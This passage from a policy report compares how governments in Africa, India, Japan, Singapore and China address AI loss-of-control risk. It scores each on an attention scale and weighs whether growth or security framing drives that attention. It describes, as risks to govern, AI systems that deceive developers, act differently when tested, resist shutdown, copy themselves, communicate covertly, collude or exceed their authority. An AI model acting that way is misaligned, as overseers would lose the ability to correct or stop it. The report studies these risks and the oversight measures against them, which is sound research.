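| Enthusiastic | 4 | 1 (Ghana) |
| Instrumental | 8 | 5 (Nigeria, Ethiopia, Kenya, Rwanda, African Union) |
| Cautious | 2 | 1 (Morocco) |

One of the four enthusiastic documents reaches the threshold, compared with six of the other ten. This gap fits the crowding-out view, but with so few documents, chance could easily produce one this large. Fisher's exact test, which suits very small samples, gives a p-value of 0.56. This means that if tone were unrelated to safety scores, a split at least this uneven would occur about 56% of the time. Only an even split, with two high scores among the four, would have been less lopsided. Leaving out the African Union, which is not a country, gives the same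 p-value.

Enthusiasm may still make a difference, because the sample of 14 documents is too small to settle the question. Even if none of the four enthusiastic documents had reached the threshold and seven of the other ten had, the p-value would have been 0.07.

The speeches and statements look more favourable to the crowding-out view. Iluobe and Selvan coded six countries as wholly or partly enthusiastic in tone, and none of them reaches medium-high for safety. Four of the other five speakers do (South Africa, Kenya, Morocco and the African Union). The same test gives a p-value of about 0.015. But the result depends heavily on South Africa, whose tone they coded as "mixed". Counting it among the partly enthusiastic countries raises the p-value to 0.09.

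The categories for tone partly restate the outcome, a deeper problem that more documents would not solve. A "cautious" document is one that presents AI as calling for restraint, and a coder who has just read several pages about risk is likely both to call the document cautious and to give it a high score for safety. Even "instrumental" includes the idea that AI needs managing. The postures are more circular than the tone categories. All four Development Champions necessarily score low for safety because limited attention to risk is part of the definition. A fair test would have to code a government's stated purpose for its AI policy separately from what it says about danger, preferably with different coders for each.

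The safety score is also the wrong outcome for this question because it mostly reflects near-term harms. Nigeria's high score does not mean it has a policy on loss of control. If structural risks are as rare in these documents as Iluobe and Selvan report, nearly all of these governments would score 0 on the attention scale, with perhaps a 1 for Morocco. The predictor and the outcome would then both be almost constant. The study is good evidence that governments focused on development can neglect loss of control, but it cannot show that this focus is the reason. Small budgets and the absence of frontier developers could also explain the neglect.

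Iluobe and Selvan themselves suggest that governments find it easier to regulate near-term harms, which have identifiable victims, than diffuse structural risks. This explanation has little to do with growth and would fit the EU's early proposals equally well.

It is not obvious that African governments are making a mistake by focusing on growth. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) calls for more attention to safety, but it also warns that influential states' focus on technical AI safety may lead the world to overlook the social and economic effects to which Africa is more exposed. One could conclude that the countries where companies build frontier models should deal with loss of control, while other countries deal with the harms they already face. Iluobe and Selvan reply that a small group of states is now writing rules that will be hard to change later, and that only one African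 country belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes. That is a good reason for African governments to take part in the discussions, but a weaker reason for a country like Benin to start testing frontier models.

### India: loss of control on the list

Outside Africa, some growth-centred governments have clearly noticed loss of control. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), which a committee drafted for India's IT ministry, are a good example because they focus so plainly on growth. Their primary goal "at this stage" is to use AI for economic growth, inclusive development, resilience and global competitiveness, and one of their seven principles is "Innovation over Restraint".

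They nevertheless list loss of control as one of six main categories of risk, on the grounds that it could "disrupt public order and safety". A short subsection proposes that people should be able to review and override AI outputs at critical decision points. Where AI acts too fast for that, as in high-speed share trading, companies should consider automatic circuit breakers. Critical sectors should have regular testing, audit trails and reporting. The committee recommends that India "require human oversight and other safeguards" against loss of control, especially where AI is used in critical infrastructure. It also mentions that advanced systems could develop covert ways of communicating with one another, which is closer to the active form than anything Iluobe and Selvan report from Africa.

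The rest of the document gives this concern little support. A ten-point overview near the beginning lists risks but omits loss of control. The suggested functions of India's AI Safety Institute include work on bias, privacy, labour and competition, but not loss of control by name. The committee sees no need for a separate AI law at present, prefers voluntary measures, and wants regulators to prioritise "real and present harm" or threats to life, livelihood or well-being.

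It also calls for an Indian risk assessment framework based on empirical evidence of harm, which a national database of AI incidents would supply. This is sensible for deepfakes and biased hiring tools. But a framework built from past incidents will tend to give little weight to a danger that has not yet caused a serious incident, which is the problem Uuk and colleagues described. A growth-centred government can therefore list loss of control as a risk and still choose a method that gives it low priority.

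In December 2025 a minister, Jitin Prasada, told the upper house of parliament that the guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI, according to Lokmat Times' *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI* (2025). That makes them sound stricter than they are, because they can recommend restrictions but companies must obey only existing laws.

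India scores 2 on the attention scale because loss of control is a named category with a recommendation. A stricter reader might give it a 1, since no institution has clear responsibility for it. The committee also proposed simulation exercises to prepare for future developments in AI. An exercise on loss of control could take India to level 4 without any new law, which shows how much the scale depends on what governments do after they publish.

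### Japan: more risks, the same goal

Japan wrote its growth framing into a 2025 act that promotes AI research and use. The act is the basis for the government's AI guidelines, its studies of AI risks and its national plan. Japan's Cabinet adopted the first plan under the act in December 2025, aiming to make Japan "the most AI-friendly country in the world". The Government of India, in a survey of other countries' rules, describes the Japanese approach as non-binding guidelines that emphasise voluntary compliance.

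That plan lists technical risks such as wrong judgements and invented facts, social risks such as discrimination and excessive dependence, and cyberattacks as a risk to national security. It does not mention loss of control. The government did promise to double the staff of its AI Safety Institute immediately, using the UK's institute of about 200 people as its benchmark.

The Cabinet Office replaced the plan less than seven months later with *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), which identifies the rapid spread of AI agents as the main change since the first plan. Japan still aims to be the most AI-friendly country, and the government now projects that faster adoption will add 0.2 percentage points to productivity growth. But the risks the plan describes are much more serious than before, including "large-scale failures caused by chains of malfunctions" and cyberattacks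 in which agents find weaknesses, plan an attack and revise it on their own. The government intends to build control functions into the design of AI models, have its safety institute evaluate frontier AI, and share information in a crisis. It will also keep the 2025 act under review.

Japan's framing hardly changed between the two plans, but its attention to severe risks increased noticeably. A growth framing evidently did not stop the government from revising its view of AI, and the first plan's promise of a review, normally every year, probably helped. But it is unclear whether growth had much to do with the revision. The Cabinet Office wants the safety institute to evaluate frontier models to deter events that threaten national security, and the most detailed measure in its section on governance concerns cyberattacks.

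Neither plan names loss of control in its English translation. The second comes close when it mentions chains of malfunctions, and it addresses passive loss of control by calling for people to retain responsibility for decisions. Based on these plans, Japan scores 1. Its score could rise quickly if the enlarged institute started testing whether models resist or evade control.

### Singapore: a host for safety research

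Singapore launched its second national AI strategy in December 2023 as a plan for the next three to five years (MDDI, *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2 to uplift Singapore's social and economic potential*, 2023). AGORA, a database of AI policies, summarizes its priorities as infrastructure, talent and trusted governance (*Singapore National AI Strategy 2.0*). The 2026 update is more openly about growth. It sets up "national AI Missions" in manufacturing, finance, transport and trade links, and healthcare, which together produced about 40% of Singapore's economic output in 2025.

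Yet Singapore has done more than most countries to promote research on AI safety. In April 2025 it brought together over 100 experts from 11 countries. That meeting led to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which combines research proposals from governments, universities and AI companies, including the UK's safety institute, Anthropic and OpenAI. A second meeting in May 2026 produced the agenda in which Bengio and colleagues list loss of control among the priority areas. Its contributors include people from Japan's AI Safety Institute and India's IT ministry. One contributor, Abhishek Aggarwal, was also on the committee that drafted India's guidelines. Singapore may therefore have helped spread concern about loss of control to other growth-centred governments, although India published its guidelines before the second meeting.

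Singapore's most relevant domestic measure is the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide for organisations that want to use AI agents. IMDA, the communications regulator, published the updated version in May 2026, after a first version came out in January. The updated version covers agents that exceed their authority, agents that appear to collude, and groups of agents whose behaviour nobody could have predicted by testing each agent alone. IMDA advises organisations to decide in advance what an agent may do and to require human approval for irreversible actions.

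One of its case studies describes Dayos, a company that automates office work and uses an agent for its own IT requests. The agent handles simple requests, such as password resets, by itself. These make up about 60% of the total. For another 30%, it diagnoses the problem and proposes a solution, which an engineer must approve. The agent is not allowed to handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes, because mistakes would be serious and hard to reverse.

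These measures help protect against an agent that wipes a database and against staff who approve whatever the software suggests. IMDA also recommends monitoring how often and how quickly people override an agent, since a reviewer who never objects may have stopped checking its work. But the guide is voluntary and meant for organisations that deploy agents, not for the developers of frontier models. It would do little about a model that deceived its developer during training.

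Singapore scores 2, mainly because of the research agenda it sponsored. It also plans to invest in AI safety and security research, and a clear commitment to spend some of that money on loss of control would raise its score to 3. The government is considering whether it needs a general AI law.

| Government | What it does about loss of control | Attention level |
|---|---|---|
| Most of the 13 African countries | Concentrates on near-term harms | 0 |
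| Japan | Addresses related failures, but does not name the risk | 1 |
| India | Lists it as a risk category and recommends safeguards | 2 |
| Singapore | Convened the experts who made it a research priority | 2 |

These scores contradict the strongest version of the crowding-out view, since a growth-centred government can evidently name loss of control as a concern. The UK, whose strategies have also centred on growth, funds the institute that Japan wants to emulate. The scores do not fit the luxury-good argument well either. Rich Singapore and the mostly poor African countries fit its prediction, but India scores higher than Japan with a fraction of its income per head. A single point on a rough scale is weak evidence, but income does not seem to explain all of the differences in score.

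A weaker version of the argument is still plausible, in which a focus on growth may make governments reluctant to go beyond advice and research, even if it doesn't keep loss of control off the agenda. None of these governments has imposed a binding duty that specifically concerns loss of control. However, none of the three Asian countries is home to a frontier developer, so such a duty would bind few domestic companies.

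### Can trust bring safety back in?

Defenders of growth-centred policy have a good answer to the charge of neglect, which is that people and companies do not adopt technology they do not trust, so a government that wants wide adoption has its own reason to pay for safety. All three Asian governments make this argument. India's guidelines put trust first among their principles because without it "innovation and adoption will stagnate", and a February 2026 government document published by the Press Information Bureau repeats the point. Japan hopes that "Trustworthy AI" will be its competitive edge. Singapore's IMDA expects organisations that manage the risks properly to adopt agents "with greater confidence".

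The argument gives an economic ministry a reason to care about safety even if it does not accept the case for catastrophic risk. It also leads to useful work. In a programme that Singapore's government helped to launch, independent firms had tested 30 AI applications in 14 sectors by May 2026. The testing methods and trained evaluators that such programmes produce could later help with loss of control.

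But the reply works only for dangers that affect trust. A shop that sees its customer-service agent giving the wrong refunds will stop using it or demand a better one, but the shop cannot see whether the underlying model behaves differently when it detects a test. Users might come to trust a model a great deal because it has been helpful and reliable for years, even if its developer could not stop it in an emergency. Their trust depends on what they have experienced, and severe loss of control is by its nature outside that experience.

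Even a well-informed customer would have too little reason to pay for protection against losing control of a widely used model, because most of the harm would fall on people who had never bought it. Economists call this an externality, and it is the usual argument for regulating pollution instead of leaving it to buyers. So even if demand for trustworthy products keeps customers reasonably safe, it will not produce enough safety for everyone else.

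Governments can also increase trust without making AI safer. Japan's first plan aims to dispel public anxiety. It includes safety measures, which are one way to do that, but reassuring people is easier. Where safety and adoption conflict, the trust argument gives no reason to choose safety. For example, the EU's Code of Practice may require a company to withhold or recall a model that its customers like. India's guidelines favour responsible innovation over caution when "all other things" are equal, which leaves open what regulators should do when they are not.

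Successful adoption can add to passive loss of control, because people tend to check a system less carefully once they trust it. Japan wants all organisations to rethink how they make decisions "on the premise of AI", and Singapore wants AI to become a routine part of public work. Japan's second plan does warn against excessive dependence on AI and calls for schools to preserve the abilities that people might lose by relying on it. Singapore's IMDA also warns that continuous human oversight of every agent becomes impractical at scale. Adoption targets, however, don't measure whether officials still check the software's work.

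## The case that a focus on security makes room for the risk

Japan's government took severe AI failures most seriously where they touched on national security, as people who favour a security framing would expect. Armies, intelligence services and civil defence agencies routinely prepare for unlikely disasters, such as a nuclear attack, and aren't expected to wait for one to happen before spending money on preparations. They can act quickly, and in secret if necessary. They could also treat an AI system that has escaped its operators as a threat without first settling whether it has goals of its own.

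If this view is right, governments that put security first should be quicker than others to name loss of control as a risk, and more likely to have emergency plans for it.

### Rivals, terrorists and uncontrolled AI

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that governments should view AI "through a national security lens". Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was running Scale AI, a data company with military customers, at the time. The paper describes three threats: rival states that use AI to dominate others, terrorists who use it to make weapons or attack infrastructure, and AI systems that escape human control.

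Hendrycks and colleagues describe several ways people could lose control of AI. It could happen passively, if companies and armies came to depend on AI so heavily that switching it off would be ruinous. One person might deliberately release a capable system without safeguards. Developers might also hand AI research over to AI systems entirely. Hendrycks and colleagues call this an "intelligence recursion" and imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would fit into a year, and people might no longer be able to follow it. If anyone ran such a process at full speed, they think, "losing control is highly likely and the default".

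A recursion is also tempting, because the state that kept control of it might gain a lasting advantage over every other. Hendrycks and colleagues connect loss of control to rivalry by arguing that a state's project endangers its rivals whether the state loses control of it or keeps it, which gives them a reason to stop it. They might begin with spying, then covertly corrupt the training process, then attack the data centre's cooling or power supply, and as a last resort bomb the data centre itself. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and believe that it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. Because terrorists are harder to deter, they propose keeping AI from them by tracking AI chips and guarding the files that make up a model, much as governments do with enriched uranium.

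The argument is that a focus on security gives governments a motive to address loss of control, and a focus on growth does not. A defence ministry would see a catastrophe that began in a foreign data centre as a threat to its own country, and would have a budget to deal with it.

But the argument for deterrence depends surprisingly little on loss of control. A rival would have reason to sabotage a superintelligence project even if it were certain that the developer could keep control, because a superintelligence that obeys an enemy is threatening enough. Making the project safer would therefore do little to protect a state from sabotage, unless the state could also show that it was not trying to dominate anyone. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest inspections for this purpose, including some by AI systems that would not reveal trade secrets. They offer less against the passive form of loss of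 control. They warn that armies may become unable to do without AI, yet they also consider AI-enabled weapons and the careful use of AI in military command increasingly essential.

### Development and security in Chinese policy

China is the best available test of the security view, though an imperfect one. The State Council's 2017 plan described AI as a new focus of international competition and set targets for the size of the industry. It also called for AI to develop in a "safe, reliable, and controllable" way and proposed international research on "robot alienation", which may mean machines turning against people. The plan scores at most 1 on the attention scale. In June 2019 a national expert committee issued the *新一代人工智能治理原则* ("Governance Principles for New Generation AI"), whose eight principles include "safe and controllable".

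Chinese leaders usually mention development and security together. At Davos in January 2025, Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier, compared development to a car's accelerator and security to its brakes, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter by the Beijing social enterprise Concordia AI. He said a driver who can't rely on the brakes can't accelerate with confidence. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so the same official phrase can refer to faulty technology or to foreign spies.

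The pairing also makes China's framing hard to classify. This report counts China as security-centred because Mark and Morison found that Chinese policy represents the problem as a "stability risk". But Sheehan and Singer (2025) judge in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that China currently gives more weight to development than to risk, "in both rhetoric and practice". So any attention China pays to loss of control is evidence about a government that pursues growth and security together.

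### How loss of control became a principle

The most detailed Chinese texts on the subject come from TC260, a committee that writes many of China's technical standards for AI. It works under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet and AI regulator. In TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024), the last item in a long list of risks is "AI becoming uncontrollable in the future". The framework describes a fairly complete version of active loss of control, in which systems acquire resources, copy themselves, become self-aware, seek power and try to take control from humans.

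The remedies were much less complete. TC260 listed loss of control under "ethical risks", next to discrimination, and offered two measures for the whole category. One was to filter training data and check outputs to prevent discrimination. The other was to give AI systems in key sectors, such as government and critical infrastructure, effective emergency controls. Only the second has much to do with loss of control, and it would not cover a model still in a developer's laboratory.

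The second version, from September 2025, made preventing loss of control one of the framework's governing principles. According to Sheehan and Singer, under a new appendix, humans should have control at critical stages so that they keep the final decision, and the proposed safeguards include circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* explains that TC260 also introduced five grades of risk, the highest being "extremely serious". *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, in the newsletter Geopolitechs, compares the first version to a declaration and the second to an instruction manual.

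TC260 has since replaced that manual. The preface to its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says that AI has begun to show signs of recursive self-improvement, and calls for vigilance about whether the speed and direction of the technology will exceed what humans can predict and control. The framework keeps the principle on loss of control and adds an appendix on the risks of AI agents. Its opening pages also call innovation and development the "first priority".

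Attention clearly increased over these two years, but it is less clear that security thinking caused the increase. TC260 revised its framework as AI systems improved, just as Japan's Cabinet Office did under a growth framing. Diplomacy also came before the domestic texts, as it had in the EU. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of encouraging statements compiled by an American group that campaigns on extinction risk from AI, quotes China's UN ambassador in July 2023 on the need for a "stop button". China signed the Bletchley Declaration that November, and TC260 presented its first framework the next year as a way to carry out a Chinese diplomatic initiative. But Sheehan and Singer believe that the second version was mainly for Chinese officials and companies, partly because TC260 published it during a domestic cybersecurity week rather than at the UN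 General Assembly a week later.

### Planning for emergencies

A security framing should matter most in emergency planning, and China moved early there. In February 2025 the government listed AI security incidents among the dangers in its National Emergency Response Plan, along with earthquakes and infectious diseases, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). Two months later, at a Politburo study session on AI, Xi Jinping called for systems of monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Zheng Nanning, the expert who briefed that session, later warned that self-improving AI systems could escape control, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on a Shanghai conference.

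China already had a law that divides emergencies into four phases: prevention, early warning, response and recovery. In September 2025, TC260 issued a guide that applies these phases to generative AI. The guide sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and advises companies to automatically monitor their models' inputs and outputs. Chinese officials, like those in the EU, fitted a new technology into an existing structure, but theirs came from disaster management rather than product safety, which is roughly what the security view predicts.

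The guide's content is less impressive. It covers incidents such as AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models, but AI Safety in China notes that the guide mentions frontier risks only briefly. Zhang and colleagues consider China's mechanisms for catastrophic risk "underdeveloped" and want regulators to make frontier developers test for dangerous abilities and commit in advance to safeguards for each level of ability. A company that follows the current guide might respond well to a hacked chatbot and still have no procedure for a model that copies itself.

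It is also unclear how far Chinese institutions plan for the worst case. Party thinking does include the idea, under the name "bottom-line thinking". Weng (翁, 2025), in *从二阶防控到四阶规避*, a paper from the Central Party School, applies it to AI by asking what a "Chernobyl accident" would look like and calling for safety thresholds, worst-case planning and redundancy. But the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated research institute, weighs the severity of a harm against its likelihood and the maturity of the technology. According to AI Safety in China, it gives loss of control "medium-low" priority because the harm would be very severe but is unlikely soon. The institute recommends long-term monitoring, but its reasoning is ordinary cost-benefit analysis, and an economic ministry could have reached the same ranking.

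China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 has not resolved the matter. In its October 2025 recommendations for the plan, the Party's Central Committee listed AI among the emerging fields in which China should strengthen its national security capabilities, along with nuclear technology, space and the deep sea. It also called for AI to be used throughout the economy. Neither passage is specifically about loss of control.

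### Control of AI or control of society?

There is good reason to suspect that "control" in these documents means the Party's control over society, since Sheehan and Singer identify control over politically sensitive content as the main driver of China's binding AI rules so far. Chinese technology policy also often uses "controllable" for equipment that foreign suppliers cannot cut off. AI Safety in China treats the slogan "safe, reliable, and controllable" in an essay on national security as a sign of concern about loss of control. That reading may be right, but the slogan alone is not enough evidence for it.

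Longer passages are easier to interpret, because they describe what would go wrong:

| Text | Wording in translation | What would be out of control |
|---|---|---|
| TC260, 2024, on the future of AI | AI "attempting to seize control from humans" | An AI system |
| TC260, 2024, on social order | "challenges to stable performance of traditional social order" | Society |
| TC260, 2024, on AI in finance, energy and transport | "loss of control caused by improper use or external attacks" | An ordinary system that fails |
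| TC260, 2025, quoted by Sheehan and Singer | "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of nuclear, biological and other weapons | Dangerous knowledge |
| TC260, 2025, quoted by Sheehan and Singer | "humans retain the final decision-making authority" | An AI system |
| TC260, 2026, preface | Whether the technology will exceed human prediction and control | AI development |

At least in TC260's frameworks, Chinese officials who call AI "uncontrollable" do mean that people could lose control of it. In the 2024 framework, TC260 listed uncontrollable AI separately from the adjacent entry on the threat to the social order, which it illustrated with changing attitudes to employment, fertility and education. If "uncontrollable" had been a code word for unrest, the separate entry would have been unnecessary. Self-replication is also an odd thing to mention in a text about unrest.

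However, in two of the six passages "loss of control" refers to something else, once to an accident or attack and once to the spread of weapons knowledge, which is a form of misuse. Counting the phrase without reading its context would therefore overstate China's attention to the risk.

The two concerns may also support each other. Sheehan and Singer write that the Party fears AI could escape human "and therefore the party's" control. A government that wants to control everything important has a strong reason to worry about a powerful system that nobody controls. Similarly, in a commentary that China Daily summarises, Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, describes the second framework as protecting national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival. A security motive can produce useful safeguards, because a circuit breaker works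 the same way whatever the reason for installing it. But a censor who checks whether a chatbot gives approved answers learns very little about whether the model would resist a shutdown.

### Statements, guidance and law

China's leaders now speak about loss of control more directly than most. In June 2026 Premier Li Qiang warned that humanity could lose control of AI if governments were slow to regulate it, according to OECD's *Chinese Premier Warns of AI Risks, Urges Global Regulation* (2026), an automated summary in a database of AI incidents. According to MIRI, Xi told a conference in Shanghai the following month that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", and called for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI under human control.

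Chinese law lags behind the concern about loss of control. The internet regulator's 2023 measures require companies to register generative AI services that could influence public opinion, and to pass a security assessment before release. Zhang and colleagues say companies must show, among other things, respect for "core socialist values", fair treatment of customers and adequate reliability. None of these requirements concerns a model that evades its developer's control. A 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law added a clause on AI but set no detailed duties, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*. The national legislature put AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but has published no official draft of a general AI law.

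Guidance may be closer to law in China than elsewhere. In 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), an interview about the latest framework, the legal scholar Wen Yuheng explains that the framework is not compulsory but that regulators can use it to assess companies. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States would. TC260 drafted a list of the necessary standards four months after its first framework, and some of them, on labelling AI-generated content, are already in force. But those standards concern content, which was already the regulator's priority.

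| Type of measure | What it does about loss of control | Level by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders' statements | Make prevention a stated aim | 2 |
| TC260's frameworks | Make prevention a principle and recommend safeguards | 2 |
| Research | A framework from the Shanghai laboratory sets warning thresholds | 3 |
| Emergency planning | Covers AI incidents in general, with brief references to frontier risks | 1 |
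| Binding AI rules | No specific duty | 0 |

China as a whole scores 3 because the Shanghai laboratory has state backing. The laboratory published a framework with Concordia AI in July 2025 that sets "yellow lines" for early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risk, including in loss of control scenarios. China would score 2 if only the national government's own actions counted.

China scores higher on this scale than India, Japan or Singapore, but lower than the EU. Unlike those three countries, it has frontier developers of its own to worry about, so its higher score need not come from its framing.

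### Adversaries, races and secrets

Critics of a security framing accept that security institutions prepare for disasters but doubt that they will prepare for loss of control. Security officials look for adversaries. Misuse always involves one, but a domestic model that deceives its own developer does not fit the pattern, especially if the government regards that developer as a national asset. A government could spend a great deal on keeping terrorists and foreign spies away from its best models without asking whether the models themselves were under control.

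There are signs of this in China. The 2024 framework lists foreign export restrictions among the safety risks of AI because they could cut off the supply of chips and software. *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control*, published by ChinaTechNews in September 2026, reported that the authorities were wary of closed American models such as Anthropic's Mythos, which they saw as a national security risk. But concern about adversaries did not displace concern about loss of control there, and TC260 expanded its treatment of both in 2025. The United Kingdom and the United States, which dropped "safety" from the names of their AI institutes that year, may be better places to look for narrowing.

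A more serious problem is that rivalry can make governments less cautious, as Hendrycks and colleagues largely concede. They fear that officials in a race might accept a chance of losing control of 10% or more if the alternative were to fall behind. They contrast this with the Manhattan Project, where the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. A 10% risk is more than 30,000 times higher. They also admit that safeguards use computing power and slow development, so they can lose priority under competitive pressure. A focus on security can thus lead a government both to notice the risk of losing control and to accept it.

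Deterrence is meant to solve this, since a state that expects sabotage has less reason to race. It works only if each side can detect the other's projects and is willing to attack them. If either condition fails, the rivalry continues without that restraint.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, think the damage has already begun. They work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, and write mainly about the United States. They start with the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr, who helped found modern risk analysis during the Cold War. Starr held that experts could estimate how likely and how bad an accident would be, but that a democratic society had to decide how much risk to accept. Engineers could then test a particular system in a particular setting against that limit. In one common scheme, the strictest level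 allows a safety function to fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed.

Khlaaf and Myers West use the term "safety revisionism" for the way AI companies and some AI safety organisations use established safety terms without following the methods behind them. Traditionally, a "safety case" is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a specific use. AI developers apply the term to broad claims, such as that a model will not try to undermine their safety measures, without specifying a numerical limit or a setting. A general test of a model's abilities can then make it look fit for military use when nobody has shown that it would work reliably in, say, choosing targets. The supposed race with China is used as an excuse for not showing this. On this view, a security framing weakens security as well as safety, because it leads to the use of unreliable and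 easily hacked systems in weapons and infrastructure.

This is a strong argument against treating general AI tests as proof that a weapon is safe. It applies less directly to loss of control, because Khlaaf and Myers West regard "existential" risks from AI as speculative and believe that talk of them has helped to justify the race. Their standard would be very hard to apply to a frontier model. Nobody can currently show that a model would deceive its overseers less than once in 10,000 opportunities, since a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. They could reasonably answer that a system nobody can assess should not be used in critical infrastructure. A government that accepted this answer would protect itself against some kinds of loss of control without believing in more extreme scenarios.

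Both papers draw on the nuclear age to argue that rivalry makes governments accept too much risk, but they differ on whether security institutions can correct this or are part of the cause.

The evidence from China's conduct abroad is inconclusive. Ding called unchecked competition over AI a "gray rhino", meaning a probable danger that people ignore, and promised that China would not compete recklessly. Some American analysts doubt that such statements mean much. One, in Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026), believes that Beijing used earlier talks on AI safety mainly to learn about the United States and often sent diplomats without technical expertise. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*, sees little willingness in China to make and keep firm commitments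 on AI safety. Both are judging a rival, but their doubts help balance MIRI's selection of encouraging speeches.

Secrecy may make loss of control harder to address, although the security view counts it as an advantage. Regulators in other countries and researchers who study loss of control need to compare failures. Khlaaf and Myers West point out that outsiders can't examine how developers build their models, because of company secrecy, or how armed forces use them, because of military classification. In a civilian example from Zhang and colleagues, the Chinese company DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for the ability to copy themselves but has not published the results. If a military laboratory found that a model resisted being switched off, it might well fix that model without telling anyone.

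The same secrecy makes security-centred governments difficult to score. China may already have rehearsed a loss of control emergency in secret, which would put it at level 4. Published records could not show this, or whether a defence ministry had privately decided to accept the risk.

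## The case that framing is a by-product of other causes

China's relatively high score on the attention scale may be due more to its frontier developers than to its framing. Its government may treat AI as a security matter because it has an industry to protect, and worry about loss of control because that industry builds the models that might escape. The industry would then explain both the framing and the attention, and neither would have caused the other.

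The sceptical view is that a government's circumstances, such as its companies, its wealth, its allies and the year it wrote its strategy, always determine both how it talks about AI and how seriously it takes loss of control. If so, a government that rewrote its strategy in the language of rights or security and changed nothing else would give loss of control as much attention as before. Researchers have not settled which circumstances matter most. *The politics of AI governance*, a project at Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, is still examining why AI policies spread and why some governments go further than others in turning principles into commitments.

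### How a correlation can mislead

A common cause can create a link between framing and attention, as in this invented example. Ten of 40 countries have a security framing, and the other 30 have some other framing. Some of the 40 host a frontier developer. A country is "attentive" if its government has done something substantial about loss of control.

| Invented data | Host a developer | Do not host one | All |
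|---|---|---|---|
| Security framing | 4 of 5 attentive (80%) | 1 of 5 attentive (20%) | 5 of 10 attentive (50%) |
| Other framing | 4 of 5 attentive (80%) | 5 of 25 attentive (20%) | 9 of 30 attentive (30%) |

The rate of attention to loss of control is 80% among countries that host a developer and 20% among the rest, whatever their framing. The last column shows a 20-point gap between security-framed countries and the others because half of the security-framed countries host a developer, compared with one in six of the others. Hosting a developer is the confounder. Framing would still predict attention in the weakest sense, that the two are correlated, but changing a country's framing would not change its attention to loss of control.

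The same numbers could also arise if security-minded governments had subsidised their AI companies for years, and this was why so many of them had frontier developers. Hosting a developer would then be a *mediator*, a step through which framing has its effect. Framing would have caused the whole gap between 30% and 50%, but an analyst who compared hosts only with hosts would see no gap and wrongly conclude that framing had no effect. An analyst can't tell a confounder from a mediator using the table alone, and would also need to know whether the companies or the strategy came first.

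A third possibility is reverse causation, in which attention to loss of control produces the framing. Officials who have seen a worrying test result might describe AI as a security matter because that makes it easier to get money and keep the results secret. The dates of the documents only partly rule this out, since officials may have been worried for a year or two before anything appeared in print.

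*The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) studies a different subject, AI use, but its statistics follow the first pattern. In all three datasets, a country's exposure to frontier AI strongly predicts how widely people there have adopted AI. Once the model also includes national income and the share of white-collar workers, exposure adds essentially nothing to the prediction.

There are too few countries to do the same properly for framing and loss of control. The sceptical view has at least six candidate confounders. Even if each were a yes-or-no question, six would sort countries into 64 groups, and only 95 countries had an AI strategy at the end of 2025. Only a handful of countries host frontier developers, so a real version of the table would have almost no countries in its first column. The candidate confounders therefore have to be judged one at a time, mostly from individual cases.

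### Frontier developers

A government whose companies train the most capable models has more reason to think about losing control of them, and more chance of doing something about it. Ministers acknowledged this in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), when they recognised their growing role in promoting outside evaluations of risky frontier models "developed in our jurisdictions". That commitment creates no work for a country where no such models are developed.

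Having an AI industry, or wanting one, also affects the language of a strategy. Wang (2025), in *Generative AI-Making and State-Making*, compared the United States, France, Brazil and Singapore, and argued that governments build up the state's powers over AI most where their leaders perceive the sharpest rivalry. That perception depends largely on a country's international position. The United States leads the technology and has an obvious challenger, so its officials describe AI as a contest. Brazil's officials have had little reason to describe it that way because the country has no serious rival nearby.

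France fits the sceptical view well. A report for the French government warned in 2018 that the country could become "a data colony" of the United States and China. By 2025, France had a national champion in Mistral, a developer of large language models, and President Macron was presenting a €109 billion investment plan as an answer to American projects. He also helped arrange a partnership between Mistral and the chipmaker Nvidia. In the same year, France set up an institute, INESIA, to evaluate AI models. France's AI industry, its language of sovereignty and its means of testing AI arrived at roughly the same time, so there is little reason to think that the language led to the institute.

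Wang's study supports this only indirectly, because its outcome is the strength of the state, not attention to loss of control. Wang deliberately chose four countries that had all strengthened their capacities, so it is hard to tell what happens where leaders feel no pressure.

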